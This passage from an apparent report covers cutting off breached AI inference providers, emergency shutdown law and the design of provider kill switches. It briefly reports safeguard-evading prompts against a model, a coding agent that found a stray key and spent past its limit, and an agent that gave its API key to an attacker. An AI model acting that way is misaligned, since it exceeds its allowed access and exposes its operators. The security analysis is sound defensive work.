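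A breach involving Qubole, a cloud data platform, shows why some signals justify cutting every connection to a provider. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, found that between 14 and 26 October somebody used credentials from a cloud account associated with Qubole to enter the accounts of Qubole's customers through roles they had created for the company. The intruder collected secrets, read stored files and tested further credentials. Stopping requests to Qubole would not have blocked this access. A customer had to remove the role's trust in Qubole's account and then replace any secrets the intruder might have found.

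The security firm Sentra noticed suspicious activity at several of its clients and alerted Wiz. A company watching only its own account might have mistaken the same activity for normal work by a trusted vendor. Customers therefore have good reason to take a credible warning from another customer or a security firm seriously, even before the provider confirms anything.

### Who may act without approval

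NIST recommends that an organisation's policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. Senior leaders may keep authority over the most disruptive actions, such as shutting down a critical service. This can delay the response if the executive with authority is asleep when the on-call engineer sees the signal. In the example, if p is 10%, each hour spent finding that executive adds $20,000 of expected loss and saves $8,000 in running costs, a net loss of $12,000.

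One solution is to authorize disconnection the way companies authorize spending, up to a set limit. A four-hour cut costs $82,000 in the example. A company that can accept this cost may let the on-call engineer disconnect the provider for up to four hours in response to a listed signal, without asking anyone. Within that time, a manager has to decide whether to extend the cut. If nobody decides, the provider should stay disconnected, since the lack of a decision is no evidence that it is safe. Lawyers should settle in advance whether the contract allows the cut.

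NIST also suggests considering automatic containment, and allowing outside companies such as cloud providers to contain certain types of incident for the organisation. Automatic containment suits actions that are quick to undo, such as disabling one key. Staff should still be able to act by hand, as NIST recommends, because an intruder may do something the rules don't cover.

A company that acts at low probabilities has to accept false alarms. If it cuts for 24 hours each time p reaches 5%, about 19 in 20 cuts will be unnecessary. Twenty such cuts cost $4.84 million in the example, and the one justified cut saves $4.8 million, so the company roughly breaks even. Most real decisions will rest on stronger evidence and produce fewer false alarms. Managers should judge each decision by what the engineer knew at the time, because if they punish one engineer for a false alarm, the next will wait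 for proof.

Practice makes false alarms cheaper. If rehearsals reduce the switching cost from $50,000 to $5,000, the two-hour threshold falls from 16.5% to about 5%.

A low threshold for cutting off a provider can also help an attacker who wants to cause an outage. A forged breach notice might persuade a customer to abandon a healthy provider, or to type its new keys into a fake website. Staff should confirm a notice through a contact they already have before moving traffic. In the meantime, they can revoke a key if they go directly to the issuer's site rather than through a link in the message.

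### The case for waiting

Investigators sometimes want to watch an intruder before acting, because finding all the entry points first could make the eventual cutoff more effective. Mandiant found intruders who had created backdoor accounts, so a provider that closes one account may alert an intruder who still has others. The intruder may then hurry to copy data, delete logs or hide a new way in.

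NIST acknowledges a trade-off between restoring service quickly and observing the attacker. It says some organisations divert an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch safely, and advises them to consult their lawyers first. It also warns that delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. In the example, once the company is sure of the abuse, each further hour of watching costs $192,000 more than cutting off the provider. Investigators who want to wait should therefore say what they expect to learn and set a deadline.

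A customer has less to gain from watching the intruder, because it can't see what the intruder is doing on the provider's machines. It can reduce the risk from alerting the intruder by revoking all its exposed keys at once. The program in Wiz's cases checked each key every 12 to 103 minutes on average, so the thieves would probably have noticed a revoked key within a couple of hours. If a company replaces its keys one by one over a week, the first failure may prompt the thieves to use the rest.

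Acting fast can also destroy evidence. Switching off a server erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's program, and deleting files can make it harder to tell what somebody stole. But responders can isolate a machine from the network and leave it running, and a customer can save its logs before deleting anything. Revoking a key normally doesn't erase the issuer's record of its past use. NIST recommends having procedures for preserving evidence, and if staff prepare them in advance, following them need not delay cutting off the provider by long.

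The strongest objection concerns end users who depend on the service. A clinic might use a model to pick out urgent messages from patients, and an hour without it might do more harm than an hour of intrusion. If C is greater than H, no probability of compromise justifies stopping the traffic, unless the intruder might be altering the answers, which could make H far larger. The clinic can still revoke exposed keys and suspend data transfers while the model keeps running. It can also reduce C by having staff ready to sort the messages. Similarly, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown of an AI system that has escaped human control if they know the shutdown's harm will be manageable.

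## Who may order a cut-off, and what contracts and law require

An engineer needs the legal right to cut off a provider as well as a good reason. A provider may suspend customers under its terms of service, a customer may leave under its contract, and some public authorities may order a suspension. The table shows how these powers usually work, although individual contracts and statutes differ.

| Who acts | Usual trigger | Notice | Who bears the loss |
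|---|---|---|---|
| Provider suspends customers | A security risk, illegal use, an unpaid bill or a legal order | Often none in an emergency | Mostly the customer, because the terms limit the provider's liability |
| Customer leaves | Its own choice to stop sending requests, or a serious breach if it wants to end the contract early | None to stop sending requests, often weeks to end the contract | The customer, unless it can prove a breach |
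| Public authority orders a stop | Imminent harm, a serious incident or a violation, depending on the statute | Sometimes none | The provider and its customers, usually without compensation |

### What a contract should settle in advance

Lawyers tend to write suspension clauses to deal with a misbehaving customer, such as one whose stolen key is flooding the service with requests. A provider with an intruder in its own systems may need to suspend customers who have done nothing wrong. If the contract doesn't cover that case, staff may lose hours asking whether a precautionary suspension would breach the contract.

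Many contracts cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. For a company that pays $5,000 a month, that cap would be $60,000. If a 24-hour cut-off costs the company $242,000, as in the earlier example, it bears at least $182,000 even if it proves the provider was at fault. Railway promised to pay more voluntarily, but customers can't count on other providers to do the same.

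A customer can usually stop sending requests immediately, because few contracts oblige it to send any. It may still owe money for reserved GPUs or a minimum spend. Ending the contract is a separate step that often requires written notice and time for the provider to fix the problem. A customer has little reason to rush that step during an incident, since closing the account may remove access to logs needed for the investigation.

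The wording of the incident-notice clause can matter more than the number of hours in it. In the cloud-host breach at Fireworks AI, if a contract had required notice within 24 hours of detecting an intruder on any system that could reach the customer's data, the deadline for telling Notion would have been 25 October. If the 24 hours had started only when the provider confirmed which data the intruder had reached, the deadline would have been 9 November. The customer should therefore ask for a notice period that starts at detection, and for a first notice that lists the data and credentials the intruder could reach.

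### Notice and exit duties in European law

Some duties apply regardless of the contract. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data for another company must report a breach to that company "without undue delay". The company responsible for the data then has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected.

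These delays add up along a chain of suppliers. Suppose a European employer's staff had typed personal data into the Notion AI chats that intruders took from Fireworks AI. Fireworks AI would have to notify Notion promptly, and Notion would have to do the same for the employer. The employer's 72 hours would normally begin only when it heard from Notion. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November, so the employer would have had until 12 November, 19 days after the intruders reached the development machines. Every company could meet its fixed deadline while the people whose data was taken heard nothing for weeks, although a regulator could still find that a company earlier in the chain had delayed unduly.

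The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter duties for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm must send its regulator a first notification within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. For example, if a bank learns of an incident from its inference provider at 9:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00, the first notification is due by 19:00 that day. These deadlines don't start until the bank knows about the incident, so it also needs a contract clause requiring the provider to notify it.

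Article 28 of DORA also requires a financial firm's contracts to allow termination in several circumstances, including a significant breach of the contract and demonstrated weaknesses in how the provider protects data. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm must also have a documented and tested exit plan. A bank that has only the termination clause isn't ready to leave, because the clause doesn't provide a replacement model.

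The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a survey of forty AI governance instruments, sets them out. A company using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's provider, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, or within ten if somebody has died and two for certain widespread or critical-infrastructure incidents. The provider may be the inference host's customer rather than the host, and a theft of stored data is not automatically a serious incident. These duties would not yet have applied to the October breaches, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

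California also requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to halt a model.

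### Stopping an AI system and stopping a host

An order against an AI system may not isolate a compromised host. If a government ordered everyone to stop running one open-weight model, hundreds of uncompromised companies would have to switch it off, while an intruder at one host could keep reading requests to every other model on that host. An order against the host would contain the intruder and leave the model running elsewhere.

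Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of the forty instruments. The table shows those most relevant to a breached provider.

| Law | Who may or must act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company using a high-risk system | Reason to think that correct use may present a risk | That company's use |
| EU AI Act | National authority | The operator fails to correct a risky system in time | Availability on the national market |
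| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Regulators | A violation that is serious or that the provider refuses to correct | The service |
| China, human-like AI rules (2026) | The service's provider | A major security threat in the service | Some functions or the whole service |
| Korea, informatization act | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The technology's operation and the services it supplies |
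| Vietnam, AI law | Developer and provider, or the responsible state agency | A serious incident | The system, by suspension or recall |

Korea's power would probably not cover the theft of Uber drivers' licence numbers, because it requires imminent physical harm. It might cover a breach in which an intruder was altering the answers sent to a hospital. The recipient of a request must comply unless it has good cause not to, but Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated organisation runs it. Korea's newer AI act lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

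Vietnam's law fits a breach more closely. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the state agency may order a suspension without waiting for them to fail to act. But the law refers to incidents in an AI system, so a host might argue that a break-in to its billing records was not one. China's 2026 rules cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. If a chatbot company rents its model from a compromised host, the chatbot company must limit or stop the service. That would cut one customer's traffic and leave the host connected to everyone else.

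None of the AI instruments in force that Perez examined covers the servers, processors or power supply on which a model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a similar gap in rules based on how much computing was used to train a model. For example, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations creates no duties for running the model after training.

General laws fill part of this gap. Perez looked only at instruments mainly meant to govern AI, which leaves out data-protection and financial law. Article 58 of the GDPR allows a regulator to ban the processing of personal data, whether or not a model is involved. Italy's regulator used this power against OpenAI in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. Under Article 42 of DORA, financial regulators may, as a last resort, require firms to suspend using a technology supplier that EU authorities have designated as critical.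 That power applies to the customers rather than the host. It is also too slow for the first hours of a breach because it follows an exchange of recommendations.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order cut off every customer from an AI model, although nobody had breached its provider. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

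The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Notion's status log, shows that Notion disabled the model at 03:04 UTC on 13 June, 5 hours and 43 minutes after Anthropic received the letter. Notion moved the Custom Agents that had been using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which was safe because Anthropic's systems and its customers' keys had not been compromised. After a breach, switching to another model at the same provider would leave the customer connected to the compromised provider.

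The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

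According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Those tests are relevant evidence, but Anthropic ran them itself and wanted to restore access to its product. The government's side is harder to assess because, as Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

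Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In his letter, Lutnick gave weight to the company's promises, which DW, relaying Reuters, lists as detecting and addressing security risks, cooperating on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Commerce had updated its assessment of the diversion risk. Public statements don't show how much the classifier mattered compared with the promises. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

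It is also uncertain whether the order was lawful. Commerce had to treat sending prompts to a model and receiving answers as an export, although the user never obtains the model. Mayer Brown points to three earlier Commerce opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and to a pending bill that would give the department power over such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can extract some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay still finds the government's reading a considerable stretch, partly because existing rules don't count potential access to technology as a release of it.

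Legion LegalTech, a customer that said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after access returned, so the suit produced no ruling on whether Commerce may do this again.

### How wide an emergency power should be

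Supporters of wide emergency powers can point to the speed of the Fable 5 order. Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence decision does. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a national authority may give an operator up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a risky system before imposing its own ban. An intruder who can copy a dataset in an hour could finish well before that deadline. Officials may also hold intelligence they can't share with the provider or the public.

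Perez offers some evidence that lack of authority is a common problem. In 632 recorded AI incidents, somebody could in principle have stopped the system but lacked the technical means or legal power to do so, and in 506 of them the gap was legal. However, two language models did most of the classification, and a fixed rule counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. In 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision, the gap was technical. The figures support giving somebody authority, but they are of little use for understanding breaches at hosting companies.

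Opponents worry that an official with this power may be wrong, or may use it as leverage. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 order took a product from very many users and removed little danger. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected because the ban was hampering their defensive work. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, criticised making policy through private letters to individual companies. A company that depends on an official's goodwill may also accept conditions that no statute requires.

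A mistaken shutdown costs more when the host has more customers. Suppose an authority shuts down a host with 10,000 customers, each of which loses $8,000 an hour without it. The shutdown costs $80 million an hour. If abuse costs each victim $200,000 an hour, the intruder must be harming more than 400 customers, or 4%, for the shutdown to prevent more loss than it causes. An order that cut off only the affected customers would be worthwhile with far fewer victims, provided someone could identify them.

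A law that lets an agency act quickly could still limit how long each order lasts. Perez proposes letting an agency order compute providers, gateways and model hosts to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The agency would have to give reasons and state the conditions for resuming service, and each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days. If it had expired after 72 hours, Commerce would have had to justify renewing it on 15 June.

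The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, has only some of these safeguards. It would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order large AI companies to restrict or shut down a system after a defined incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. It covers the companies that operate the technology, not compute providers or gateways, so it might not reach every party needed to isolate a compromised host.

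Legal limits on an order's scope work only if the provider can carry them out. Commerce's order applied to foreign nationals, but the only workable control Anthropic had affected everyone. To stop one customer or model without affecting the rest, an authority needs the provider to have already built a switch that can do so. The authority also needs a way to prove that its orders are genuine.

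## How a provider builds a kill switch that works

A kill switch is a control that a provider prepares in advance to isolate something quickly. It may cut off anything from a single key to the whole service.

### Five levels

Three parts of the provider's systems handle a request before it reaches a model. A load balancer spreads traffic across many machines, an API front end receives each request, and an authentication service checks the request's API key for the front end. Large providers may also divide their service into cells, self-contained copies that each serve a share of the customers. The table shows where a typical switch takes effect at each level and what it leaves running unless the provider adds a separate stop.

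| Level | Where it takes effect | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Authentication service | New requests with that key | Open streams, jobs already submitted, the customer's other keys |
| Customer | Authentication service and API front end | New requests and logins from the whole account | Queued batch jobs, fine-tuning runs, links to stored files |
| Model version | API front end or router | New requests to that version | Other models, and jobs that have already loaded the version |
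| Cell or region | Load balancer | New traffic to those machines | Every program on the machines, and their outgoing connections |
| Whole service | Load balancers and the outer network | All incoming traffic | Programs and outgoing connections, until the provider blocks or powers off the machines |

Most of these switches refuse new requests, but a provider is already handling many others when the order comes. Models usually send an answer piece by piece over a connection that stays open, called a stream, and some applications use one connection for many requests. If the front end checks the key only when the connection opens, revoking the key doesn't close the connection.

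A batch job is a large set of requests that a customer submits at once for the provider to process later. Once queued, it normally runs under the provider's own permissions, so revoking the customer's key doesn't stop it. A thief who submits one just before losing the key may never collect the results, but the customer still gets the bill. Fine-tuning runs have the same problem, and stopping one abruptly can waste days of computing. If the run saves its state every hour, the provider can pause it and lose at most an hour's work.

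Stored files need a separate cutoff because many storage services issue signed download links that work until a set time. Until then, anyone with the link can use it, regardless of the account's status.

Outgoing connections are the easiest to forget. A load balancer controls only incoming traffic, so an intruder's program on a machine behind it can keep sending data out or using a storage key that a customer gave the provider. Stopping that requires a firewall rule on outgoing traffic. Refusing customers' requests at the front end would not have affected the program that attackers ran on Fireworks AI's development machines.

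A provider can also switch off one function for everybody. Fireworks AI did this after its breaches, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews (2026). It turned off self-service upload and download of datasets for batch inference and training, kept its training toolkit available, and moved other training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. This closed a route to the kind of data the intruders had taken, without affecting live inference. The company also didn't have to work out which customers to cut off.

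### Why a revoked key keeps working

Propagation delay is the time between an isolation order and the moment the last machine carries it out. Suppose an engineer revokes a stolen key at 10:00. The authentication service records the change and copies it to every region by 10:01. A front end that looked up the key just before the change arrived has cached the old answer, storing it temporarily to avoid repeating the lookup. If the cache lasts five minutes, the front end accepts the key until 10:06. A connection that the thief opens just before then may stay open for ten minutes, until 10:16.

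The delays add up because each can begin just as the previous one ends. In Wiz's second case, one address made roughly 36 calls a second with a stolen key. At that rate, a thief could make about 35,000 calls in 16 minutes, assuming they can keep sending requests over the open connection. If each connection carries only one answer, new calls stop at 10:06, after about 13,000.

Signed tokens can make the delay much longer. The authentication service issues a cryptographically signed statement such as "this is customer 812, valid until 11:00". Front ends check the signature themselves, which is fast and works even if the authentication service is down. But a front end that only checks signatures cannot detect a revoked token.

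| Design | Time to the last accepted call | Calls at 36 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute signed tokens, ten-minute connections | 71 minutes | 153,000 |
| Five-minute cache, ten-minute connections | 16 minutes | 35,000 |
| Five-minute cache, front end rechecks open connections when the cache expires | 6 minutes | 13,000 |
| Provider sends a list of revoked keys to every front end, which closes matching connections | 1 minute | 2,200 |

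Wiz's two cases cost about 4 cents a call and Mandiant's about $2, so the 35,000 calls would cost between $1,400 and $70,000. The list in the last row overrides both caches and signed tokens. To use it, a provider has to check every request against the list and track which connections belong to which key. Shortening the cache is simpler, but going from five minutes to 30 seconds means the authentication service has to handle about ten times as many lookups.

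Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured the delay from outside Google. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon's team at the security firm Aikido created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. The team kept its request rate low to avoid straining Google's systems, so it can't rule out a longer window for a thief who sends more requests.

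Acceptance of deleted keys also varied. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In one test from three regions, the first-minute success rate was 82% from the eastern United States, 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. If an engineer tries a deleted key once and it fails, that therefore shows only that one server has registered the deletion.

A worldwide service can't avoid some delay, but it doesn't need 23 minutes. Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, and its newer keys for the Gemini models in about a minute. Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

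Even a few seconds' delay before a revocation takes effect can be too long if the stolen credential can create others. Leon cites earlier research on Amazon's cloud, where a deleted access key could still create new credentials for about four seconds, which is plenty of time for a script. The provider should therefore block the creation of credentials before it starts revoking them, or the intruder may replace them as fast as staff remove them.

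### Ceilings on each key

No one can revoke a stolen key until they notice the theft. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in an August security update that a thief had used one of its keys for three weeks. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine meant to be protected by a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login and left the application exposed to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent provided it.

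The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker reached anything sensitive. But the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived to alert METR, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on such a key. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic and to spurious rate-limit errors (refusals meant for customers who make requests too quickly). The internal usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to every user.

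The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day. A spending limit of $1,000 a day would have kept the loss to about $21,000, even if METR had noticed nothing for the whole three weeks. An organisation that runs large evaluations couldn't work under a single $1,000 limit, so it would need a separate key and limit for each project. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

A budget alert only helps if somebody reads it. VPN Central's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* cites Google's warning that budget alerts don't cap usage. A configured spending limit may not cap it either. In an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports a monthly bill of $812.47 against an organisation limit of $600. According to the post, the user's own coding agent had found a key in a settings file and used it after the agent's allowance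 ran out.

Delayed billing data could also let spending pass a genuine limit. At the $2,000 a minute in Mandiant's case, a limit based on figures ten minutes old would overshoot by $20,000. A provider can avoid this by deducting the maximum possible cost of each request before running it, then crediting back the unused amount.

Ceilings can cut off legitimate use. A shop's help chat may hit its limit and stop working if it becomes popular overnight, and an attacker with the shop's key can use up the allowance on purpose. Customers should be able to raise a ceiling quickly, but not with the key it limits. A ceiling also does not protect data, since a thief may be able to download a file with a few calls that use little of the allowance.

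### When the permission service is down

If a front end can't reach the service that checks permissions, it must either accept requests unchecked (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed).

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows the danger of failing closed. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the ticketing company Ventrata's copy of Google's incident report, traces the outage to Service Control, which checks whether API requests have permission and are within quota. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed Service Control in all of them. Customers' requests failed even though the services behind the check were mostly working. Google decided to redesign Service Control so that it could still serve requests when one of its checks failed.

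But an intruder may be able to crash the permission service. If a provider's front ends accept every key whenever that service is down, the crash makes all the revoked keys work again. METR's incident began with this kind of flaw, on a much smaller scale.

The provider can decide separately for each check whether it fails open or closed. If a quota check fails open for half an hour, some customers use more than their share, but an identity check that fails open could let strangers read customers' files. Front ends can instead check identity against the last permissions they received and a local copy of the list of revoked keys. Existing customers keep working, revoked keys stay blocked, and nobody can use a key the front end has never seen. The provider would have to limit this to perhaps an hour, because it can't revoke anything else in the meantime unless the list travels by a separate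 route. Creating keys and downloading model weights should fail closed from the start, since customers can usually wait for both.

Failing closed is also weaker containment than it sounds. According to BTW Media, Google's outage did not directly affect streaming resources that were already running. An intruder might likewise keep an open connection while the provider turned new customers away.

### Who or what may fire the switch

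Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against a mistake, a disgruntled employee or a single stolen login, but it takes longer. If each person on call has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, two particular people will both answer in time only 81% of the time, while at least two out of five will answer 99.95% of the time. Both figures assume that people's chances of answering are independent. They won't be if everyone relies on a messaging system that the incident has taken down, so the team needs another way to reach each other.

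A provider could reasonably let one engineer suspend a key, a customer or a model, but require approval from any two of five engineers to suspend a region or the whole service. If the second approval doesn't come within a few minutes, the first engineer can still suspend the worst-affected keys, customers or models one by one. Reversing a suspension should need two people at every level, because an intruder gains more from reopening a connection than from closing one.

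Software can act faster than either, which would matter against a thief who gives 22 seconds' warning, as in one of Wiz's cases. But an automatic switch can make mistakes just as quickly. Lucidworks (2026), a search-software company, found on 7 August that a regular cleanup job had been marking active integrations for deletion since 5 August. The job had invalidated credentials that customers' applications were using, and the company had to turn the job off.

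A limit on automatic suspensions would contain such errors. For example, a host with 10,000 customers might let software suspend at most ten of them an hour and have it call an engineer before suspending an eleventh. A real attack on hundreds of customers would also hit that limit, but the software would call an engineer within seconds. Suspending a credential is better than deleting it, because staff can reverse a suspension without asking the customer to install a new key.

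Automation also misses attacks that look like normal work, as Uber's alerts did, so a provider needs a manual switch however good its detection is.

Customers may object when a provider revokes their keys without asking, but there is a precedent. In May 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, suspected that somebody had read secrets in Spaces, its service for running applications. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* says that it revoked a number of Hugging Face access tokens found among those secrets and emailed the affected users. It also removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had done what, and improved its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens.

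Hugging Face revoked the tokens without users' consent, which probably broke some applications that no thief would have touched. Waiting for each user to act would have left some tokens working until the slowest user read the message. Hugging Face could revoke the tokens only because it had issued them. Braintrust, whose software monitors AI applications, found an intruder in one of its Amazon cloud accounts in May 2026. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company locked the account and replaced its internal credentials, but had to ask customers to replace the keys that AI companies had issued to them. A provider that stores such keys should arrange in advance how it will ask the issuers to suspend them.

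### Keeping the switch out of an intruder's reach

Staff usually revoke keys and suspend customers through the control plane, so an intruder there could block or reverse those actions, or suspend every customer. The provider therefore needs a kill switch whose logins, network path and method of stopping machines are separate from the control plane's.

Ordinary outages are another reason for this. On 18 November 2025, a network supplier's error kept some users from opening OpenAI's developer site for about three hours, while OpenAI (2025) reported that API traffic stayed healthy. A customer who discovered a stolen key that morning might have been unable to open the page for revoking it while the thief's calls still went through. During Google's June 2025 outage, the page for announcing incidents was also down, and Google took about an hour to post the first notice.

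*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) covers switches inside AI chips, not cloud services, but it helps in thinking about how an intruder might attack the kill switch itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that stop it from working unless they regularly receive a signed licence. A circuit generates a random number, an outside authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature before allowing more use. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.

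Petrie considers what happens if somebody steals or destroys the authority's secret key. A thief could issue unlimited licences and defeat the off-switch, while destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. The effects are reversed at a cloud provider that sends signed orders to stop, where an intruder who steals the key can shut down the service, and destroying the key leaves the provider unable to shut it down.

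The same defences apply in both settings. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together and keeping signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Encrypted backups in different places protect against deletion. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips. A provider could similarly give each cell its own key, so that one stolen key could stop only one cell. Stop orders should also carry a unique number and an expiry time, or an intruder who recorded one could send it again later.

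An intruder might also block the shutdown order. Petrie's chips avoid this with a dead man's switch, which stops them when no licence arrives. A provider could do the same by giving its front ends permits that last ten minutes. Responders who had lost the control plane would stop issuing permits. But any fault that kept the issuer down for longer than ten minutes would also stop the whole service. Petrie suggests licences lasting days to allow time to repair a broken network link. That would be far too long for a host, where a thief making 36 calls a second could make more than three million in a day. A short permit makes most sense for a few sensitive functions, such as exporting model weights, which can stop for an hour without much harm.

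None of this helps if an intruder controls the machine that should obey the order, because the intruder can delete the program that receives it. Ansari rated twenty ways of controlling models while they run and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial use, but were ready only if the company running the model cooperated. An intruder in full control of a server can keep it from carrying out the order even when its owner is willing to cooperate. The provider then has to stop the server from outside, by blocking it in the network or asking the cloud host to disconnect it.

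### Testing the switch

Using an untested kill switch can cause an outage. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, described such an outage on 5 December 2025. The company was raising the amount of each request its firewall could inspect from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch meant for misbehaving firewall rules.

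Cloudflare had used its kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but it had never applied the switch to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the results that the rule would have produced. On Cloudflare's older proxy servers, this triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years. Websites on those servers that used a common set of firewall rules returned error pages. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Notion was unreachable for many of its users at almost exactly the same time and blamed an upstream network provider (Notion, 2025). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as harmed by a system meant to improve reliability.

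The faulty code behind Google's outage had also passed a region-by-region rollout, because no policy triggered it until 12 June. Testing a kill switch therefore means trying every level of it on every type of target, including rare ones. A provider that has only suspended ordinary customers doesn't know what will happen when it suspends one with a dedicated deployment, a running batch job and a fine-tuned model that shares a base with other customers.

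The speed of the switch made Cloudflare's error worse. Cloudflare had sent out the larger inspection limit gradually, but the order to disable the tool reached its entire network within seconds. A kill switch needs that speed, but a provider can first try a narrow order in one cell for a minute, then let the rest follow automatically if error rates stay normal. At 36 calls a second, the extra minute lets through about 2,200 fraudulent calls, a small harm compared with a worldwide outage. This precaution has little value for an order to stop the whole service, because that order is meant to cause an outage.

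A drill should measure how long people take to decide, how much time passes between the order and the last successful request, and how many requests succeed in that time. The method Leon used on Google's keys works for the last two. The team creates a test key, sends a few requests a second from several regions, revokes the key, and keeps sending for some time after the last success. The team should also leave a stream open, a batch job in the queue, a fine-tuning run in progress and a download link unused, then check what happened to each.

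Suppose a drill starts at 2:00 a.m. with a mock report of a stolen key. The on-call engineer orders the cutoff at 2:18, and the last test request succeeds at 2:27. In those nine minutes the team sends 2,700 requests, five a second, and 1,080 of them (40%) succeed. A thief making 36 calls a second would have got about 39,000 through before the order and 7,800 after it. Letting the engineer act sooner would help this provider more than improving the software.

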